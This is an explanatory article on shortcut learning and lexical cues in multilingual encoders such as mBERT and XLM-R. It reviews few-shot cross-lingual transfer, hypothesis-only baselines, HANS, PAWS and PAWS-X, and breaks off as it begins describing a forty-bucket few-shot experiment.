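# Shortcut learning and lexical cues in few-shot fine-tuning of multilingual encoders

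## Multilingual encoders, few-shot transfer and shortcuts

A multilingual encoder is a neural network, pretrained on text in many languages, that turns a sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a small classifier can take as input. Developers use encoders to classify text, for instance to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones or to sort news stories by topic. Labelled examples for such tasks are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. So a developer who needs a classifier for German or Swahili often trains the encoder on English examples first, then adjusts it with a handful of examples in the new language. Researchers call this few-shot transfer.

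Few-shot transfer needs only a few labelled examples in the target language, and it raises accuracy on many tasks. It is less clear what the network learns from those examples. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer* that the adapted models rely mostly on shallow word cues, such as the presence of "nicht" ("not") in a German product review, and that these cues generalise poorly. Relying on such a cue is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network solves its training task with a rule that stops working when conditions change.

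### Pretraining and fine-tuning

mBERT and XLM-R, the two encoders that matter most here, descend from BERT, an English model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). Its pretraining needs no labels. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and picks 15% of them at random. It replaces most of these with a blank, and the network predicts the originals from the words on both sides. A tenth of the picked tokens are replaced with random ones instead, and another tenth are left unchanged, because the texts that the finished model classifies contain no blanks. To fill the gap in "She poured the milk into a ___", the network needs some grammar and some information about milk. As it trains on roughly 3.3 billion words, its predictions improve, and so do the vectors it computes for each token.

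mBERT, short for multilingual BERT, is the product of the same procedure run on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one vocabulary for all of them. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out that mBERT receives no marker for the language of its input, and that nothing in its training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar vectors. It nonetheless transfers between languages. When they trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never seen a labelled word in Hindi's own script. From English to Japanese the figure was only 49%, perhaps because the two languages order their words differently.

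Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), a year after BERT. They trained it on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, in versions of 270 and 550 million parameters. They also found that adding languages to a model of fixed size can reduce accuracy, because the languages have to share its capacity. Average accuracy on a translated inference test fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

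Pretraining leaves a network that can fill gaps but cannot yet classify anything. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, supplies that. Software puts a special token in front of every input, and the final vector at that position, call it *c*, serves as a summary of the whole text. The classifier on top is one matrix with a row of weights *w* for each label. It gives label *i* the probability

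p(i) = exp(wᵢ · c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · c),

so the label whose row best matches the summary vector wins. The standard BERT has summary vectors of 768 numbers, which means that a task with three labels adds 2,304 weights to a network of about 110 million. Fine-tuning as Devlin and colleagues designed it adjusts all of them, old and new. A few labelled examples can therefore change more than the final decision: they can change how strongly the summary vector responds to a particular word.

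Many tasks involve two sentences. Software joins them into a single input with a separator between them, so the network can compare every token of one sentence with every token of the other. Two such tasks recur in the research on shortcuts.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Given the premise "A woman is slicing bread in her kitchen", the hypothesis "Someone is preparing food" is entailed, "The kitchen is empty" is a contradiction, and "The bread is fresh" is neutral, because the premise neither entails nor contradicts it. The usual multilingual test is XNLI, for which professionals translated English pairs into 14 other languages.

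Paraphrase identification asks whether two sentences mean the same. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" do not.

### Encoders beside large generative models

Many people still fine-tune encoders, mostly where speed or cost is the deciding factor, although large generative models can do all of this from a written instruction. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) list classification, recognizing names in text, re-ranking search results, and producing the vectors behind document retrieval, with small models running on ordinary processors and edge devices. They work for a company that builds encoders, so they have a stake in encoders remaining useful. Roitman's practitioner's guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), lists similar jobs for fast classifiers working alongside a generative model: flagging spam, choosing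 which tool an agent should call, and checking a response before a user sees it.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned English encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English classification datasets. The encoders matched or beat the generative models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency, which supports the economic case for encoders. But each encoder had 25,000 to 560,000 training examples, so the comparison doesn't apply to an encoder fine-tuned on only eight Swahili examples.

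Developers also keep building new multilingual encoders. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza et al., 2026) presents a family covering 35 languages, with adaptations for biomedical and legal text. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller et al., 2025) extends coverage to more than 1,800 languages and reports that mBERT has largely dropped out of use while XLM-R remains ubiquitous. The mmBERT base model scores 77.1% on XNLI, against 74.6% for the XLM-R of comparable size, and 87.7% against 85.9% on PAWS-X, a multilingual paraphrase test. These gains are modest for six years, and an average score does not show whether the newer model depends less on word cues.

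### Few-shot transfer

The simplest way to carry a task into a new language is zero-shot transfer, in which a model is fine-tuned on English and then run on the other language without any labelled examples in it. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, measured how much accuracy this loses. mBERT reached 82.8% on the English part of XNLI. Its accuracy was 7.8 points lower in French and 33 points lower in Swahili, where it scored about 50% on a task where guessing gets a third right. The losses were largest for languages unlike English and for languages with little text in the pretraining data.

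Their remedy was a second round of fine-tuning on a few examples in the language of interest. Zhao and colleagues later named the two rounds source-training and target-adapting. Source-training is fine-tuning on plentiful data in one language, normally English. Target-adapting continues from the source-trained model with a few labelled examples in the target language. The method is attractive because the labels are cheap. Lauscher and colleagues estimated that labelling 1,000 inference pairs would cost about $10.

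How much a few labelled target-language examples help depends heavily on the task. In dependency parsing, where the model works out which word each word of a sentence attaches to, ten target-language sentences raised mBERT's average score from 53.0 to 66.7. In natural language inference, ten examples made almost no difference (65.92% before, 65.89% after), and a thousand raised the score to only 68.2%. These results are consistent with small samples mainly teaching words and local grammar, but they aren't strong evidence for it. The parser started from a much lower score, with more room to improve, and Lauscher and colleagues trained the two models differently. For parsing, they froze the encoder and trained only the component on top.

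Without fine-tuning on English first, mBERT reached 40.2% on XNLI with 1,000 target-language examples and 34% with 100, which is about chance. So nearly all of its skill at natural language inference comes from the English stage, and any shortcuts it learns there are likely to transfer too.

The "ten examples" of Lauscher and colleagues are ten in total, but for classification tasks Zhao and colleagues count examples per class, written K. A bucket, their term for one sampled set, holds 24 examples when K = 8 in three-way inference.

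### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the term "shortcut" with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned to classify them by location.

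Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they carry:

- Some rules fit the training examples and nothing else. A network that memorised each picture would fail on a matched test set, meaning fresh examples drawn in the same way as the training data. This is overfitting.
- A shortcut fits the training examples and passes the matched test too, then fails on data that differ in some systematic way. Location is such a rule, and so is counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
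- The intended rule, here shape, passes the matched test and goes on working when position or size changes.

A high score on a matched test therefore cannot show whether a model learned the intended rule or a shortcut. Telling them apart requires a challenge set, a collection of test examples built so that the suspected shortcut often gives the wrong answer. Someone also has to specify which rule was intended, because location and shape predict the label equally well in the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this choice depends on the observer. Collecting more data of the same kind usually doesn't help either, because a bias in how people gather examples remains however many they gather.

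With a handful of examples, overfitting and shortcuts are easy to confuse. Suppose a model sees five German reviews, one for each star rating, and only the one-star review contains "nicht" ("not"). The model then gives one star to every review containing "nicht". If its accuracy on ordinary reviews falls, it has overfitted an accident of the sample. If its accuracy rises because unhappy customers write "nicht" more often, the rule is a shortcut, and it will fail on a review that says the watch was not expensive and works beautifully.

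### Single-word cues, pair overlap and shared vocabulary

"Nicht" is a single-word cue, a word whose presence the model treats as evidence for a label. Geirhos and colleagues recount a well-known English case involving BERT. On a dataset of arguments, detecting "not" was enough to pick the right line of argument more often than chance. BERT had seemed to reason, but its performance dropped to chance once researchers removed such regularities from the data.

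Sentence pairs allow a different cue, pair overlap, which is the share of words the two sentences have in common. The two flight descriptions above use the same six words, so their overlap is complete, but their meanings differ. A model that answers "paraphrase" whenever overlap is high will be right about most everyday pairs, because people who restate something tend to reuse its words. The same goes for answering "entailed" in inference. Two English challenge sets, HANS for inference and PAWS for paraphrase, consist largely of pairs with high overlap, and this rule gives the wrong answer on many of them.

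Single-word cues and overlap cues should transfer differently between languages. A rule about "not" can affect German only if the encoder gives "nicht" a similar vector, or if German examples teach the rule afresh. A rule about pair overlap depends on the same tokens appearing in both sentences, which can happen in any language. Source-training in English should therefore pass on an overlap rule mostly intact, while a small target-language bucket would be a likely source of new single-word cues.

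In this field, "lexical overlap" often means pair overlap, but it is also used for shared vocabulary, the words that two languages have in common. Pires and colleagues, for example, count the word pieces that appear in names in both the training and test languages, and divide by the number that appear in names in either. Zhao and colleagues use the phrase in both senses in one paper, for the scrambled sentence pairs of PAWS-X and for the portion of English vocabulary that also occurs in another language's buckets. The two quantities are independent. A Hindi sentence pair can have complete pair overlap even though Hindi and English use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary.

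Vocabulary shared between languages mostly helps, whereas word overlap within a sentence pair can mislead a model, but how much it helps is unsettled. Pires and colleagues found that mBERT's ability to recognise names in a new language hardly depended on shared vocabulary, with scores between 40 and 70 even for language pairs that shared almost none. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found a much larger effect by controlling the shared vocabulary directly. They trained bilingual models from scratch and, in one condition, treated every Spanish token as distinct from the identical English token. After fine-tuning on English inference, the model with the normal shared vocabulary scored 74.6% on Spanish XNLI and the model with none scored 42.7%, while their English scores differed by only two points. These were small generative models trained on two languages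 each, and earlier experiments with bilingual encoders had found only slight differences, so the result may not carry over to mBERT or XLM-R.

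## English tests of word cues in inference and paraphrase models

Nearly all of mBERT's inference ability comes from its English training, so English data are the first place to look for shortcuts. In 2018 and 2019, several groups measured how well a model could do on English test sets using little besides words. Some withheld part of the input to see how accurate the model remained, while others built challenge sets.

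### Inference without the premise

Nobody can tell whether the hypothesis "The kitchen is empty" contradicts a premise without reading the premise. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time in a balanced three-way dataset.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 inference pairs built from photo captions, it classified 67.0% of test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a more varied set that supplies the usual English training data for XNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres seen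 in training and 52.3% on unseen genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The cues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. A crowd worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. With repetition, workers developed habits. For an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a number, and for a neutral one, they added an adjective or a purpose. For a contradiction, they added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that the person in the photo was sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. Some may come from the instructions, whose worked example about two running dogs had "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed sentence and a purpose ("to catch a stick") in the neutral one.

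To find the telltale words, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This measure is zero when a word is as common under a label as it is overall, and it grows as the word becomes more concentrated under that label. They added 100 to every count so that a word that occurred only a few times couldn't top the list by chance. "Cat" ranked high for contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Even the most predictive words were uncommon, so the 67% must come from many small cues. Sentence length was also a cue, since half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

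Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a stronger neural classifier. On six, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains came on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write, with 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. On a dataset that software had generated from templates, the classifier reached 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues allow that some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because a reader with general knowledge can often guess that a statement is true without any premise, which is different from exploiting the habits of crowd workers.

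A high hypothesis-only score proves that cues are available, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which their fastText classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Such gaps would be expected if the model relied on the hypothesis, although the examples the classifier got wrong may be difficult for other reasons too. The 72.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give, so the model was also using the premise.

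These models predate BERT, but BERT also has trouble with negation. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reports that a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI scored 89.5% on the ordinary development examples and 44.2% on new pairs that contain negation. With MNLI training, the score dropped from 83.0% to 60.6%.

Deleting examples that contain a cue word can create a new cue. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove such cues either. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 had generated, so the patterns in GPT-4's hypotheses resemble those in the crowd workers'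 and may be more regular. Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers as a check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one on top of a pretrained encoder, and it also scores well above chance without the premise.

Datasets can be made resistant to such cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool a current model. Hypothesis-only classifiers did poorly on the result, but in the second and third rounds a full model trained on the new data scored only about 43%, within two points of its hypothesis-only counterpart. With most of the easy cues gone, the models of 2019 gained little from seeing the premise as well.

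Some of these artefacts survive translation. *AmericasNLI* (2021) describes an inference test in indigenous languages of the Americas, translated from the same family of English data. A hypothesis-only model trained on machine-translated examples averaged 44.2%, compared with one third by chance. Only XLM-R without any adaptation to these languages failed to beat chance from the hypothesis alone, presumably because it could barely process them.

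### Balancing "not" in a test of arguments

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) is the source of the case of BERT and the argument dataset, which Geirhos and colleagues cite as a typical shortcut. Each example in the dataset has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant, or unstated assumption, that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

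BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77% on this, three points below people without training in the task. Its median run scored 71%. Niven and Kao doubted that it could know enough about search engines and monopolies to manage this, and went looking for words that gave the answer away. They defined three quantities for a word *k* in a dataset of *n* examples:

- The applicability of *k* is the number of examples in which it occurs in one warrant and is absent from the other.
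- Its productivity is the share of those examples in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one.
- Its coverage is applicability divided by *n*.

With two options, a cue is worth exploiting if its productivity is above 50%. "Not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% over the whole dataset. But its productivity was only 52% in the test portion, where the rule "choose the warrant with *not*" would barely beat chance. Niven and Kao describe "not" as the strongest of many cues, including "is", "do", "are" and word pairs such as "will not".

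Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without claim or reason, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best result by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. They conclude that these gains account for the remaining six points. This is not very convincing, because it compares only the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the median run was worse with an added reason or claim than with warrants alone.

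Their balanced test set is much better evidence. For each argument, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Every warrant is right once and wrong once, so any rule that depends only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%, so it had not learned how a warrant connects a reason to a claim.

The paper that introduced the dataset, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), had already come close to this finding. It reports that neural models did no better than guessing after the reversed arguments were added to their training data, and treats this as a sign that the task could not be solved by looking at words. Niven and Kao's result makes it seem more likely that balancing the data had removed the word cues and the models had nothing else to rely on.

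The training set contained 1,210 arguments, and BERT failed to train in five of the 20 runs. The result shows what BERT learns from a small sample on a hard task, and it doesn't rule out that BERT could learn to follow arguments from more data. Few-shot transfer uses far smaller samples, but it starts from a model that has already learned the task in English.

### HANS and the overlap rule

Pair overlap is harder to isolate than a single-word cue because it depends on both sentences, whereas a single-word cue can be removed by balancing one word. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set HANS to test three rules that a model might apply instead of working out whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The overlap rule predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The premise may contain other words, so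 this is a one-sided version of pair overlap. The subsequence rule is a special case of the overlap rule that predicts entailment when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule that applies when that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five where the rule's prediction is correct and five where it is wrong. A template is a sentence frame with slots for nouns and verbs. Software filled each one 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 examples. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly do what any verb describes. Otherwise a model could reject an absurd hypothesis, such as a book reading a student, without considering the premise. For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear in the required patterns at least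 50 times in MNLI.

They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so guessing between the two outcomes gives 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rule was right:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
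| Overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, but BERT scored far lower because it gave the answer the rule predicts in the great majority of cases. Three older models did the same, mostly with even lower scores on the counterexamples.

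Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', showed no bias towards "entailment".

Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt the overlap rule. Among training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 fit the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first. Complete overlap is also rare, occurring in about 2,400 of nearly 393,000 training pairs, so very few examples would teach a model to use word order.

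To test whether BERT could do better on HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. It then scored about 100% on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. It may have memorised the templates, so they also tested it on templates withheld from training. BERT handled some unfamiliar constructions well. But when the training data included passive sentences only where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT replaced its overlap rule with a rule about passives and rejected every passive example in which the hypothesis did follow.

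### One hundred runs of the same training

The 16% in the table comes from one fine-tuned model, and another run of the same training could have given a very different figure. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classifier added to BERT and the order of the training examples.

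All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93% of the labels on average. On the HANS examples where the overlap rule is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On the simplest of these, in which the subject and object swap places ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), one model got none right and another got 66% right.

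Other results varied less. No model scored above 14% on examples where the subsequence rule is wrong, or above 4% on passive sentences that contradict the overlap rule. So all 100 models had adopted shortcuts, and chance mostly determined how strongly each one relied on overlap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that perform equally well on MNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this on the same models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They blended the weights of two models, θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, and measured the error on ordinary MNLI data as α went from 0 to 1. The error stayed low when both models did well on the overlap counterexamples or both did badly, but it rose at intermediate values of α when one did well and the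 other did badly.

The models fell into two groups. Those in the smaller group behaved as if word order did not matter. Those in the larger group were less likely to follow the overlap rule but more likely to follow the constituent rule, a different shortcut that relies somewhat more on grammar. Juneja and colleagues found the same kind of split among BERT models trained on pairs of questions. With longer training, the models at the centre of the worse group moved further into it.

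In transfer between languages, a single source-trained model is therefore one draw from a wide distribution. Its English test score doesn't measure how much it depends on word overlap, and if two encoders are compared using one run of each, any difference between them may be due to chance.

### Does HANS measure overlap or unfamiliar grammar?

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that HANS makes the overlap problem look larger than it is. They first distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. The first kind, such as a director's name in a film review, is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, and a good model should ignore it. The second kind, such as "not" in "The price will not rise", is needed to understand the sentence, but a model should not rely on it alone.

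They express this with two probabilities from the study of causation. Take a feature value *x* and a label *y*, and write Y(·) for the label that an example would have if someone changed the feature:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y ). Among examples that have the feature and the label, this is how often the label would change if the feature did.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y ). Among examples that have neither, this is how often adding the feature would produce the label.

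A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, and so does word overlap in inference. If the premise is that an actor paid a doctor, replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap, and the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. An ideal model's answers would therefore depend on overlap to some degree.

A researcher can test whether a model ignores a director's name by changing only the name. Testing whether it treats word overlap as sufficient for entailment is harder, because the researcher has to keep overlap high and make the hypothesis false by some other means, such as a passive or the word "probably". The score then depends on whether the model can handle the passive or "probably".

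Joshi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on HANS with their accuracy on pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. The standard-size BERT model scored 12.9% and 82.5%. They point out that many of the HANS constructions are rare in MNLI, so the models may fail partly because they cannot parse unfamiliar grammar.

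A HANS score is not an estimate of how often a model will go wrong on everyday text. The large differences in scores between HANS templates also support this. The original BERT correctly labeled half of the pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the clause after "if" or "unless", but none of the pairs in which it repeats the other clause, although both kinds test the constituent rule.

But the MNLI figure also has a problem. With a threshold of 80%, a ten-word hypothesis can contain a word that the premise lacks, such as "never". More than half of the complete-overlap exceptions in MNLI's training set have a negation only in the premise. A model could therefore get many of these pairs right from a single word, without attending to word order. The true extent of the overlap problem on ordinary text probably lies between the two figures.

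Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain the whole pattern on HANS. "The doctor visited the lawyer" has very familiar grammar, yet the 100 BERT models averaged 19% on pairs of that kind. Unfamiliar grammar doesn't explain why the errors run in one direction, either. A model that could not parse a sentence might guess, and it would then make errors on both entailment and non-entailment pairs, as the crowd workers did. BERT instead answered "entailment" almost every time. The two explanations are compatible if BERT relies on word overlap when it has not learned how the grammar affects the answer.

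### PAWS: swapping words to break the rule

Paraphrase data have the same weakness. The Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labeled as paraphrases or not. Only about 1,000 pairs consist of two questions with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. QQP therefore provides little training signal for distinguishing "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York".

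Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, set out to produce such pairs in bulk. Their method has several steps:

1. Software tags every word in a sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template.
2. It refills the template with the words of the same sentence, each used once and only in a slot with its own tag. In the flights example there are two slots for places and two places to put in them.
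3. A language model scores the results. The best new sentence survives if its log-likelihood is at most 3.0 below that of the original, which removes most of the nonsense.
4. People correct or reject what is left, and five of them judge whether each pair is a paraphrase. Only pairs on which at least four agree go into the experiments.

Swapping usually changes the meaning, and 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. With only these pairs, identical words would become a cue for "not a paraphrase", so Zhang and colleagues needed paraphrases with equally high overlap. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept results whose counts of each word were close to the original's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9), favouring those with some reordering. About 95% of these were paraphrases.

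Then they combined the two sources. Each original sentence *s* has a swapped version *t* and a back-translation *b*. Normally *b* is a paraphrase of *s* but not of *t*. Since *s* and *t* contain the same words, the pairs (*s*, *b*) and (*t*, *b*) have the same word overlap, apart from small corrections. Overlap therefore carries no information about the label within such a set.

PAWS has 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia. A BERT model trained on ordinary question pairs scored 90.5% on held-out question pairs but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a program that labels every pair a paraphrase. Five other models scored between 29% and 39% on the same pairs.

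When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on ordinary questions. DIIN, which has only 590,000 parameters and no language-model pretraining, reached 83.8%. A bag-of-words model, which has no information about distant word order, rose only from 29% to 30%. On the Wikipedia part it scored 55.8%, exactly the share of pairs that are not paraphrases. PAWS data can teach word order to a model that can represent it, but this takes thousands of examples, and BERT and DIIN were still improving at the end of the training set.

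A model trained only on PAWS gains nothing from the overlap rule, because the rule doesn't work on its training data. Its score on PAWS test pairs shows how well it handles word order after this training, but is little evidence of whether the same encoder would rely on overlap after training on ordinary paraphrases.

### PAWS-X

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professionals translated about 4,000 test and development pairs from the Wikipedia part into each language, and each pair kept the label of its English original. Translating was simpler than repeating the swapping procedure, which would have required good taggers and name recognisers in each language. A machine translation service translated the 49,401 training pairs.

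The translators received the two sentences of each pair separately. This kept them from smoothing over differences between the sentences, but it also introduced new ones. In one German pair, "Slovak" is unchanged in the first sentence and becomes "Slowake" in the second. In a Chinese pair, the name "Four Rivers" is in English in one sentence and in Chinese in the other. Word overlap is therefore somewhat lower than in the English originals. This can happen to both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so it gives the overlap rule no obvious advantage.

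mBERT trained on English PAWS and applied directly to the other languages scored between 82% and 86% in French, Spanish and German, and between 70% and 76% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With machine-translated training data in all the languages, its average rose from 78.6% to 87.2%. A bag-of-words model stayed around 50 to 55%. Yang and colleagues conclude that PAWS-X measures sensitivity to word order and structure, and the bag-of-words result supports them. The zero-shot scores also show that whatever mBERT learned about word order in English carried over to a considerable extent, less so to languages with a different sentence structure.

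Source-training on PAWS has by then already removed the incentive to use overlap, which matters for reading the few-shot results on PAWS-X.

### Paraphrases that look different

All PAWS pairs have high word overlap, but people often restate something in different words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a dataset built from paraphrases with as little overlap as possible. Training on PAWS alone leaves out such pairs, as well as loosely related pairs that share a few words.

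Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, measured the consequences. They fine-tuned the base version of XLM-R on the English Wikipedia part of PAWS and tested it on ten collections of sentence pairs. Some contain only paraphrases, such as sentences that a linguistic annotation manual treats as equivalent. Others contain none, such as the neutral and contradictory pairs of XNLI. For comparison they asked Llama 3, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, whether the two sentences were paraphrases. The table gives the error rates on eight of the ten:

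| Test pairs | Paraphrases among them | XLM-R trained on PAWS | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 44% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| MRPC (sentence pairs mined from the web) | 67% | 33.4% | 23.6% |
| Sentences with very high similarity ratings | 32% | 54.1% | 56.2% |
| Sentences with lower similarity ratings | none | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| SICK, less related pairs | none | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| XNLI, neutral and contradictory pairs | none | 26.7% | 12.3% |
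| Equivalent sentences from an annotation manual | all | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| The same news text at different reading levels | all | 5.3% | 14.7% |

XLM-R looks far better than Llama 3 on PAWS-X alone. But it labeled more than a third of the SICK pairs as paraphrases although people had rated them as different in meaning, and its error rate on MRPC was about the same as that of always answering "paraphrase". It did well on a couple of collections, including the news text, but every pair in them is a paraphrase, which favors a model that predicts "paraphrase" too readily. Averaged over the three types of task, XLM-R was wrong 27.5% of the time and Llama 3 20.9%.

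Michail and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a pattern specific to PAWS because of the artificial way the dataset was made. To test this, they replaced some of the non-paraphrases in the training data with easy ones, whose second sentence was chosen at random from elsewhere in the set. Replacing a quarter of them reduced the average error slightly, to 26.3%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%, and the model then classified 79% of the SICK pairs as paraphrases. They also tried new training labels from Llama 3, but these made the results worse, and the cause remains unresolved in their paper.

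The construction of PAWS suggests part of an answer. Every training pair has high overlap, so the model doesn't learn how to classify pairs with low or moderate overlap, and its answers on them are largely accidental. Adding a modest number of random pairs provides examples with low overlap. With too many, most non-paraphrases share almost no words, and overlap becomes a good cue again. If this is right, other mixtures should do better. Zhang and colleagues' result for BERT is encouraging, since the model did well on both PAWS and ordinary question pairs after training on the two together. They did not test it on anything like SICK, though, so how well it would generalize to such data is unknown.

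## The forty-bucket experiment: where few examples help

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a handful of target-language examples improves an English-trained model, and how much the result depends on which examples a developer labels. For each language and task, they drew 40 buckets of these examples, fine-tuned an English-trained mBERT on each bucket separately, and reported the mean and spread of the 40 scores.

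### Six tasks and their buckets

Four of the tasks are classification tasks. In MLDoc the model sorts news stories into four topics, and in MARC it predicts the star rating of an Amazon review, from one to five. The other two are XNLI, which uses inference pairs, and PAWS-X, which uses paraphrase pairs. With K = 8, a bucket therefore holds 32 news stories, 40 reviews, 24 inference pairs or 16 paraphrase pairs. The number of target languages ranges from five for MARC to 14 for XNLI.

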